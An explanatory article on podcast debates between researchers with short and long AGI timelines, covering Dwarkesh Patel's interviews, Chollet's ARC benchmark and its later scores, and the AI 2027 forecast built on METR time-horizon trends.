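# Podcast debates between researchers who expect AGI soon and researchers who expect it decades away

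## The interviews, the people in them and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Researchers disagree by decades about when anyone will build it, and from 2023 to 2025 they aired much of that disagreement in long podcast interviews, above all on the Dwarkesh Podcast. People who expected AGI within a few years seldom appeared in the same recording as people who expected it around 2045, so hardly any of these interviews were direct debates. Instead, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, would put one guest's argument to the next.

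Patel was already asking guests about each other's views in the summer of 2023. That June, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a detailed model of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research make AI progress ever faster. Eight weeks later Patel asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether Shulman's model made sense to him. Amodei thought the basic logic was likely but suspected that every detailed version of it would go wrong somewhere. In October Patel told the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that Amodei seemed to expect human-like systems much sooner than Christiano did, and asked what he would say to Amodei in a debate about it.

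Some arguments came up again in later interviews. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, used the term "unhobbling" for changes, such as adding tools or time to think, that let a model use ability it already has. In April 2025 Patel put that idea to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two forecasters who had just founded the company Mechanize. Besiroglu replied that five years earlier one could have said the same of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and that no amount of unhobbling would have made it general. A month later Patel interviewed two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, and one chapter of that interview is titled "Why are LLMs 'baby AGI' but not AlphaZero?" (An LLM, or large language model, is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks.) When Amodei came back in 2026, the interview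 had chapters on slow adoption and on learning from experience, two objections that had come up throughout the 2025 episodes.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the absent party cannot correct the host's summary. Patel also doesn't always believe the case he presents. Before he interviewed François Chollet, a Google researcher sceptical of LLMs, he asked people who were bullish on them why the models did so badly on Chollet's puzzles. In *Francois Chollet*, Patel called their explanations "somewhat contrived" and then put them to Chollet anyway.

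### The host and his method

Patel studied software engineering and told Douglas and Bricken that he first thought of the podcast as a way into founding an AI start-up. In the notes to *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, a 2024 interview, he credited much of what he knows about the field to conversations with those two. People from the field also help him prepare. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he described dinners at which he, Aschenbrenner, Douglas and a couple of others worked out what to ask the next guest. As a result, the same argument can appear as Patel's question in one episode and a guest's answer in another. When Aschenbrenner explained how a model might learn by working through problems as a student does, Patel pointed out that listeners might recognise the idea, since it had been part of his question to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, one episode earlier.

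Patel is not a neutral moderator, and he doesn't pretend to be. He disclosed in April 2025 that he had invested in Mechanize, and Google's Gemini was among that episode's sponsors. In June 2025 he published an essay titled "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", and by December he was describing himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He estimated in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that he had switched sides on the idea of an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing for an interview about *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of one. He has also turned the interviews into a book, subtitled "An Oral History of AI, 2019-2025".

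The shortest of the main interviews, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), lasts 44 minutes. The Aschenbrenner interview lasts four and a half hours, and Patel split the eight-hour Shulman interview into two episodes. Patel publishes transcripts with chapter headings, usually time stamps, and sometimes links to the papers discussed, so readers can quote a guest exactly and respond to specific passages. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the guest's claims by time stamp and indented his replies beneath them.

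Researchers have reason to listen because many of the guests build the systems being debated. Several guests also timed announcements to their interviews. Aschenbrenner released his essay series *Situational Awareness* on the day of his interview, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced their million-dollar ARC Prize on the day of theirs, and *AI 2027* came out together with its episode. The interviews appeal to people in policy because guests have time to give explanations that would be cut short in a hearing. Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that models were two to three years from potentially enabling large-scale bioterrorism. When Patel later asked him to make that concrete, Amodei also clarified what he thought various people had misunderstood.

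Other long-form programmes covered the same topics. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Rodriguez questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, about espionage and robot factories. The non-profit published the full transcript. Machine Learning Street Talk goes into more technical detail. Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*, brought Kokotajlo's forecast to a general audience on his programme *Interesting Times*.

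### The main episodes

Guests from 2023 to 2025 included heads of AI companies, independent forecasters and three veterans whose scepticism about current methods drew particular attention late in 2025. One was Richard Sutton, whom Patel introduced as a founding father of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The others, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, had co-founded OpenAI and since left it.

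| Date | Length | Guest | Employer at the time | Headline forecast or claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2 h 44 min (part 1) | Carl Shulman | Future of Humanity Institute; adviser to Open Philanthropy | About half his credence on AGI arriving in the scale-up of the next ten years or so |
| August 2023 | 1 h 58 min | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Two or three years to a model that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's talk |
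| October 2023 | 44 min | Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | 50% by 2028, for a machine that does the cognitive things people typically can |
| October 2023 | 3 h 7 min | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for AI able to build a Dyson sphere |
| June 2024 | 4 h 31 min | Leopold Aschenbrenner | His own new investment firm; formerly OpenAI | 2027–28, for AI as smart as the best experts and almost a "drop-in remote worker" |
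| June 2024 | 1 h 34 min | François Chollet, with Mike Knoop | Google; Knoop co-founded Zapier | LLMs alone will not lead to AGI |
| April 2025 | Over 2 h 35 min | Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo | Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten; Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project | In their scenario, AGI in 2027 and possibly superintelligence in 2028 |
| April 2025 | Almost 3 h or more | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize; formerly Epoch AI | Around 2045 (Erdil) or some five years sooner (Besiroglu), for AI that does all remote work |
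| May 2025 | Over 2 h 15 min | Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken | Anthropic | White-collar tasks automated within five years, even if algorithms stop improving |
| September 2025 | 1 h 6 min | Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | LLMs are a dead end |
| October 2025 | 2 h 25 min | Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs | AGI is still a decade away |
| November 2025 | 1 h 36 min | Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | AI is moving from an age of scaling to an age of research |

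A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy. Christiano took the term to mean roughly a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking. The table gives no year for Chollet, Sutton or Sutskever because their main claims were about method.

The figures are also less certain than they look in a table. Patel described Christiano's timelines as "relatively modest" in the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* (2023), and people have quoted the 40% ever since. Christiano told Patel that his numbers were six to nine months old and "pretty made up". A few minutes later he noticed that his guesses for the separate steps implied about 60% by 2040, and said he had no idea which of the two figures he would endorse on reflection.

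### Terms

Most guests use "AGI" to mean something close to the definition above, but few define it as carefully as Legg. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel pressed him on what a machine would have to do to qualify. Legg wanted a broad suite of tests covering the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Once a system matched human performance on all of them, he would invite people to look for a task that ordinary people can do and the machine can't. If they tried hard and found none, he would accept that AGI had probably arrived.

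In these interviews, a timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A short timeline means within about five years of the interview, and a long timeline means a decade or more after it.

Many forecasters state a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Legg's 50% by 2028 is a median. He joked that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, when he had only said that the odds were even. The median can differ from the most likely year. In 2011, Legg described his belief about human-level AI as a log-normal distribution with a mode, or peak, in 2025 and a mean of 2028. This distribution rises quickly and falls slowly, so the chance of a long delay makes the mean later than the mode. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, the mode is e^(μ−σ²), the median is e^μ and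 the mean is e^(μ+σ²/2). Counted from 2011, a mode of 14 years and a mean of 17 give a median of just under 16, or about 2027. The same forecast can therefore be summarized as 2025, 2027 or 2028, depending on whether the mode, median or mean is used.

A crux is a point of disagreement between two people that, if settled, would shift one person's view on the main question. Patel looks for these. When he asked Erdil and Besiroglu what would show them that they were wrong, Besiroglu said it would be a substantial update if an AI could finish an arbitrary new video game released after its training ended.

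### How the bar moves the date

Aschenbrenner and Erdil both gave a date for a "drop-in remote worker". In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected something close to one by 2027 or 2028. He described an AI colleague on Zoom and Slack, such as a software engineer, that works on a project independently, writes a first draft, takes feedback and tests its own code. When Patel asked Erdil for his date ten months later, Erdil said around 2045, meaning a system that can do literally everything anyone does remotely.

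Even if Aschenbrenner and Erdil agreed completely about what AI will be able to do each year, their forecast dates could differ by the time AI takes to get from doing one expert's job to doing every remote job. Aschenbrenner could count his forecast as met at the first point, while Erdil would wait for the second. Someone who required AI to do all work would wait even longer, until robots could also do physical jobs such as laying pipe.

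Legg has estimated a similar interval. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises a later interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, in which he applied his even odds by 2028 to "minimal AGI", an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people perform. He expects "full AGI", which covers the whole human range, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after that. His forecast can therefore be 2028 or the early 2030s, depending on the definition. Alexander and Kokotajlo would expect a much smaller gap, so the definition matters much less to their forecast, because in their scenario AI first learns to speed up AI research and the remaining human abilities follow quickly.

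Patel's comparison of Christiano with Amodei had the same problem. He took Christiano's 40% by 2040 to be a much longer timeline than Amodei's two or three years, but the forecasts were about different things and could both come true. Amodei meant a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and he had said that models might take over most AI research, or seriously change the economy, only later. Christiano meant an industrial civilisation vastly larger than ours, and thought AI would have to be doing human jobs a couple of years before that.

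Different thresholds for AGI do not account for the whole spread in dates, though. When Patel asked Besiroglu for his date, Besiroglu said it depended on whether the system had to do everything or most things. Erdil, his co-founder, settled on everything. By that standard, Besiroglu's date was still about five years earlier than Erdil's and about twelve years later than Aschenbrenner's. The twelve-year gap is twice the longest interval that Legg allows between minimal and full AGI.

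## Whether language models reason or only recall: the ARC Prize interview of 2024

Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about whether LLMs reason or mostly recall what they have read. If LLMs already reason, however poorly, larger ones may reason well enough to count as AGI, but if they mostly recall, making them larger gives them little beyond more to recall. François Chollet argued to Patel in June 2024 that LLMs mostly recall, and he had a test on which he thought recall would be of little use.

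### Skill and intelligence

The test grew out of Chollet's objection, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that researchers measured progress by comparing AI systems with people at particular tasks, such as board games. A developer can give a program as much skill at a game as they like, by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have learned it with an ability that also works for other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, since its skill may come from its developers' intelligence.

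Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The definition takes account of priors (what the system knows at the start), experience (the practice or data it gets) and generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the test departs from the practice). Without its weighting terms, his formula averages this ratio over the tasks, for a fixed level of skill:

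generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Under Chollet's definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new task, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. A system could do thousands of jobs and still score low if someone had trained it heavily on each of them. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to measure intelligence, and he didn't present this as the one true definition.

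### One puzzle

His measure was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. One puzzle in the 2019 paper has a red object that moves. In this simplified version, R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell:

```
          Example 1      Example 2      Test
Input     . . . . .      . . R . .      . . . . .
          R . . B .      . . . . .      B . . . R
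          . . . . .      . . B . .      . . . . .
```

Output    . . . . .      . . . . .
          . . R B .      . . R . .          ?
          . . . . .      . . B . .
```

Red moves two cells right in the first example and one cell down in the second, so no fixed shift fits both. "Move right or down until the squares touch" fits both, but it doesn't cover the test grid, where blue lies to the left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" covers all three grids, so the solver should put red in the second column.

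Real puzzles have 3.3 examples on average, up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to choose the output grid's size and fill in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The puzzles rely only on what he calls core knowledge, such as ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry, which children have by about age four.

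By Chollet's own argument, skill at ARC doesn't prove intelligence either, because developers might produce it with large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge. He acknowledged in the paper that ARC might have shortcuts. Judging whether a high score shows intelligence therefore requires knowing how the system achieved it.

### Recall and generalization

In the interview, Chollet described an LLM as a "big interpolative memory". Training fills it with facts and patterns, including small reusable programs, such as the steps for adding two numbers. When a prompt arrives, the model fetches a program that fits and applies it. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning in one sense, but he cared about another sense, which was building a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones when nothing in memory fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed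 number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could manage shifts of three or five because those are common online, but failed at nine, although the method is the same.

Patel offered two counter-examples. The first was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which models scored about 95%. In one problem, the model is told what fractions of a class fall into three age groups and has to work out how many students are left. Chollet called GSM8K a memorization benchmark, since a model can store a template for such problems and fill in the numbers. Patel replied that people also learn maths through years of drill. Chollet agreed that nobody can reason without memorized building blocks.

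Patel's second example was Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. He said that Google's Gemini 1.5 model could translate into it after Google put a dictionary and a grammar book in the prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. If models could really learn new things from a prompt, he said, they would do well on ARC, whose puzzles are much simpler than a language.

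That was Chollet's weakest answer. He offered no evidence for the template, and because he treated ARC as the deciding case, he could count success at anything else as recall. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a close reading by a listener who mostly sides with Chollet, leaves open who made the better case here. It seems odd that a model could translate Kalamang but fail at puzzles for children.

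Patel then asked whether enough recall becomes generalization. He brought up "grokking", in which a small network memorizes the answers to addition problems and then, with more training, finds the rule. Chollet explained this as compression, because a model with limited room does better to store one short general program than many separate answers. He agreed that this produces generalization and that LLMs have some of it, but he thought it was local, meaning that it covers new cases close to the training data. To get further, he wanted to add program search, which tries combinations of simple operations until one reproduces the examples. A neural network would guide the search, because there are far too many possible programs to try them all.

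Chollet thought recall could never be enough, mainly because the world keeps changing. Many insects get by on hard-wired behaviour because their surroundings are predictable enough, but people meet situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met, and no training set can include them all. Patel complained that Chollet was using different words for the same thing. If a child can solve any algebra problem, we say the child has learned algebra, but Chollet would say that a model with the same ability had memorized it. Chollet replied that most of what people learn in school is memorization too, but that people can also do something else when nothing they have memorized applies.

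### The human baseline

How bad the models' ARC scores looked depended on how well people did. Chollet said that smart people should get 90–95% and that average people had scored about 85%. Patel pointed out that the average came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who may not resemble the median person. If ordinary people's scores vary widely, a model with a low score might still fall at the bottom of the human range.

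Patel cited Jack Cole, a competitor who had reached about 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters, a thousandth of the size of the leading models. Chollet answered that Cole had trained the model on millions of artificial ARC puzzles, whereas five-year-olds can do well the first time they see such puzzles. Cole also retrained the model briefly on each test puzzle, and without that step it would have scored 1–2%. Chollet admired this retraining because it let the model learn during the test.

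It also turned out that the Mechanical Turk workers behind the 85% had solved puzzles from the training set, which is easier than the test sets. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that they would get about 70% on the harder puzzles. Patel was therefore right to distrust the number, though 70% would still have been far above the score of any LLM that simply answered a prompt.

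### Whether most jobs need this kind of intelligence

Patel asked several times when in the day a programmer has to do something that an LLM couldn't do by fetching a template. Chollet first said that every hour of anyone's life is full of novelty. He also said that a boss would probably notice on the first day that a new programmer was an LLM, and that there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024.

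About ten minutes later, Patel described a world in which a company had recorded every remote worker's screen, trained a model on the recordings and replaced all the workers. Chollet now said that memorization can automate almost anything that doesn't change. Asked if most jobs are like that, he said "potentially". He insisted that automation isn't intelligence, but this was a large concession, because it means AI could do most of people's cognitive work, which is what most guests mean by AGI, without being intelligent in his sense.

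Patel had suggested that a large network might already be doing program search internally. When Chollet asked why it then couldn't find the very short Python program that solves an ARC puzzle, Patel conceded that this was a fair point. Chollet also agreed that LLMs were at the early part of a spectrum that leads to general intelligence. When Patel asked what he would conclude if a model reached 80% within a year, Chollet said that we would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, as long as nobody had trained the model on material that anticipated the test.

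By then the disagreement had narrowed to how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning. Patel's friends who expected AGI within a couple of years also believed that scale alone wasn't enough. They planned to reward models for chains of thought that ended in correct answers, and they expected this to be fairly easy. Chollet thought it was the hard part. He also called it an empirical question, and the first evidence came within days.

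### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text, along with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model then wrote about 5,000 Python programs attempting to implement the puzzle's hidden rule. Greenblatt ran them on the puzzle's examples, picked the 12 most promising and had the model write about 3,000 corrected versions. He then submitted the three most common answers from the programs that got every example right.

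The method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles, and each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. The work took six days and cost about $40,000 in OpenAI fees. The public puzzles were on the internet, so GPT-4o had probably been trained on them. But in official testing by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, the method still scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle, compared with 5% for GPT-4o on its own.

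Greenblatt argued that people could no longer hold all three of these beliefs: that a decent ARC score takes some learning on each puzzle, that choosing among a few thousand programs isn't learning, and that LLMs never learn from a prompt. He rejected the third. He reasoned that nobody would find the right rule among 6,000 random Python programs, so GPT-4o must have used the examples to get close to it. He also found that the model often misread the colours in a grid, so some of its failures had nothing to do with reasoning. In the interview, Chollet had dismissed the idea that models had trouble reading the puzzles.

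Chollet saw the result as support for his own proposal, in which a neural network suggests programs and a Python interpreter checks them. This was consistent with the interview, where he had called a code interpreter legitimate. Greenblatt replied that if any use of Python counts as a hybrid system, it isn't very interesting to say that AI needs one. A commenter under Greenblatt's post proposed a cleaner test, in which Chollet would be wrong if an LLM could take a puzzle as a prompt and return the finished grid without an interpreter.

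### From o3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's o3 came close to meeting that condition in December 2024. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, reports tests on 100 unpublished puzzles. An early version of o3 solved 75.7% of them with six attempts per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 a puzzle. A person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version on about 300 puzzles, three quarters of the public training set. Chollet had said that training on millions of puzzles would be cheating, and this was far fewer.

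The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing power per answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists its best complete result as 53%. The model scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a new set in the same format whose puzzles combine several rules. Ordinary people average about 60% on that set.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. It puts the solver into a small game without instructions, so the solver has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. In spring 2026 Semafor reported that the best models scored below 1%, and that Chollet would regard any rapid improvement as real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to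 ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 almost completed the test in September.

The table combines these with later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and scores that ARC Prize published at the end of 2025. A dash means the system has no score or cost listed there.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | – | – | $26 |
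| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | – | – | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | – | $2.52 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement steps by Poetiq | – | 54% | – | $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | – |
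| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | – |

Cost matters here because a developer can raise accuracy by spending more on computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

The set-up also makes a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry only its own written notes from one move to the next, in a run that cost about $26,000. When OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the score rose to 99.9%, for about $19,000. The companies had already argued about this over the summer. The Decoder reported that Chollet considers it fair to use general settings open to every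 customer, but not software built for the benchmark.

### What the scores refute

Chollet read o3 as confirmation of his view. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", he wrote. There is good evidence for that. Models grew enormously between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, while the ARC score rose from 0 to 5%. So o3 didn't refute the claim that an LLM that answers straight away won't cope with new puzzles, however large it gets. Chollet still held this view a year later, when he wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

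GPT-6 Astra is harder to fit into this account. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the more favourable set-up and 35.2% in the other. GPT-5.5 had scored under 1% a few months before. Astra's scores suggest that much of its ability is in the trained network and doesn't depend on a long search before each move. Even at this setting, though, Astra isn't a pure recall system, because it still plays over many moves and can write notes as it goes.

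Chollet made the stronger claim that deep learning can only generalize locally and that a general system would need program search as its outer structure. Whether the scores refute this depends on what counts as a program. He argued that o3 does search, through possible chains of thought, and that each chain is a program in ordinary language, though he admitted he was speculating about how o3 works. He also said that o3 differs from what he had proposed because it can't run its programs to check them and it learned to write them from human examples. If he meant that a general system needs the design he described in 2024, in which neural networks guide an outer search engine, the results count heavily against his claim, because a system without that design solved the puzzles.

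If a chain of thought is enough, Chollet's claim holds, but it no longer separates him from Patel's friends, who had also said that models needed deliberate reasoning on top of scale. They disagreed with him about how hard it would be to add, and they were right. Mike Knoop, who launched the prize with Chollet, had expected ARC to take years, but o3 passed 85% in six months. Chollet wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating, and he has since brought forward his own date for AGI.

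Astra's results also bear on Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their moves. Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient by this measure. Chollet's formula, though, treats moves as only part of experience and also accounts for prior knowledge. Astra started with far more prior knowledge than any player, so the comparison doesn't show that it is more intelligent by his definition.

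It is also unclear what a correct grid proves. *PotARCin* (2026), a test built on the original puzzles, tests whether a model that solves one has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. That would weaken both sides' arguments, because neither the low scores of 2024 nor the high scores of 2026 would be strong evidence about general intelligence.

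ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. Chollet's conclusion that LLMs alone won't lead to AGI could therefore still be true. But in 2024 he could answer the Kalamang example by asking why a model that learns languages fails at simple puzzles, and anyone making that reply now would have to cite a different task.

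## The April 2025 pair: an intelligence explosion in 2027, or full automation around 2045

Chollet's puzzles take a person a few minutes, but most jobs involve work that takes weeks. By the spring of 2025 the argument about timelines had shifted to that longer work, and Patel released two interviews about it. On 3 April, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo presented *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows the same year. On 17 April, Ege Erdil said that AI would take until about 2045 to do all remote work, and Tamay Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier.

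The two pairs agreed about most of what AI could do at the time and about what it would do next. Kokotajlo expected that by the end of 2025 agents would no longer make basic mouse errors but still couldn't work alone for long. Erdil thought they could book a flight by then. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that they had looked at the same papers and numbers as people who expected AGI in 2027 but had reached a totally different conclusion.

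### From unreliable agents to automated coding

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can help with AI research. The last column shows how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Early agents | Order food or add up a budget, unreliably | – |
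| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solve well-specified coding problems very fast, but fail at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Design and run experiments almost as well as the top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Do all coding better than the best engineers | 4 |

Computing power grows throughout. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the model that OpenBrain sells in late 2025 takes fifty times as many, and its new data centres can handle a training run ten times larger than that. OpenBrain also trains directly for long tasks. It pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing such tasks, and trains Agent-2 almost continuously on video games, coding problems and research tasks. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

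Even so, algorithms improve only four times faster, because coding is only part of research and chips for experiments are scarce. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, so AI as a whole advances about twice as fast. In their scenario, that speedup is enough to set off the intelligence explosion.

The scenario depends on AI learning to do long tasks within two years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, told the podcast host Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo expected this because his intuition was that models were already very good at most other things and mainly needed training in this one. Kokotajlo made a more general argument to Patel, saying that when AI can't do something, he asks whether anyone has trained it to, and often nobody has. He added that people had repeatedly taken a limitation of LLMs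 as proof that the whole approach was doomed, only for new models to overcome it a year or two later.

Patel asked why, in that case, models that had read everything weren't making scientific discoveries. Kokotajlo said a training environment for discovery would be very hard to build, and Patel suggested that this might be a reason for longer timelines. Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario, companies automate coding before anyone solves that problem, and the coding agents then help with everything that is left.

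### The trend behind the date

To put a date on automated coding, the team used a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR defines the length of a software task as the time a professional needs to complete it (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024. If the faster trend continues, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2027, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which warns that real forecasts will have larger errors than this extrapolation.

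Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, asked when this trend would produce a "superhuman coder". They meant AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of the company's computing power. They started from 15 minutes, the length of task that the best public model completed 80% of the time, and from a doubling time of four and a half months. They then gave similar weight to two curves. In one the doubling time stays the same, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Without their smaller adjustments, the arithmetic looks like this:

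| Forecaster | Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date with steady doubling | Date with ever faster doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | 10 working years | 16 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The choice of curve moves Lifland's date by three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times never add up to more than 45 months, so AI would reach any time horizon, even a thousand years, by December 2028. If each takes 5% less, that limit moves to September 2032. The faster curve is reasonable in that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, and the same may be true of AI. But Lifland and Jurkovic said it was unclear whether this applies to AI, and they had only a few data points to suggest it.

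Their full simulation gave both of them a median of 2027. For Lifland, that is earlier than even the faster curve in the table gives, probably because the simulation also lets AI speed up research along the way. The team later found that a coding error had exaggerated this speedup in a second method, making its median about nine months too early.

The year in the title didn't come from these calculations. Lifland told Filan that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication that median had moved later, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Comparing 2027 with 2045 therefore means comparing a most likely year with a median. For the superhuman coder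 alone, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch put it at 2033. Alexander told Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario.

### From test tasks to real work

Patel put METR's trend to Erdil as evidence for short timelines. Erdil objected that METR can only use compact, self-contained tasks with a clear score, such as repairing a model that someone has deliberately scrambled. Real research involves huge codebases and vague instructions. We can infer that a person who does well on METR's tasks would make a good researcher, because people also have the ordinary abilities that nobody thinks to test, but we can't assume that an AI has those abilities.

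Lifland and Jurkovic had noticed this problem and tried to allow for it in their second method. It starts from the date when AI gets near-perfect scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap. Lifland allowed six months for learning to work from a vague description without ready-made tests, and three for coping with very large codebases. The FutureSearch forecasters allowed 18 and 11 months. The medians for all seven gaps add up to about three and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace for Lifland and more than six for FutureSearch.

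Most of these numbers are guesses. *Comments on AI 2027* also objects that people are bad at judging what a task requires, so new gaps turn up once AI has closed the old ones. The same document includes the reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, along with the concession that people once thought chess would require AGI. The step from benchmarks to real jobs is the weakest in the case for 2027, because a steep curve on METR's tasks can't show how many other abilities a real job needs.

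### Old skills and new ones

Erdil and Besiroglu thought it needs many. They relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI tends to progress fast on things people find hard and slowly on things people find easy. For example, computers could multiply 100-digit numbers before they could do almost anything else.

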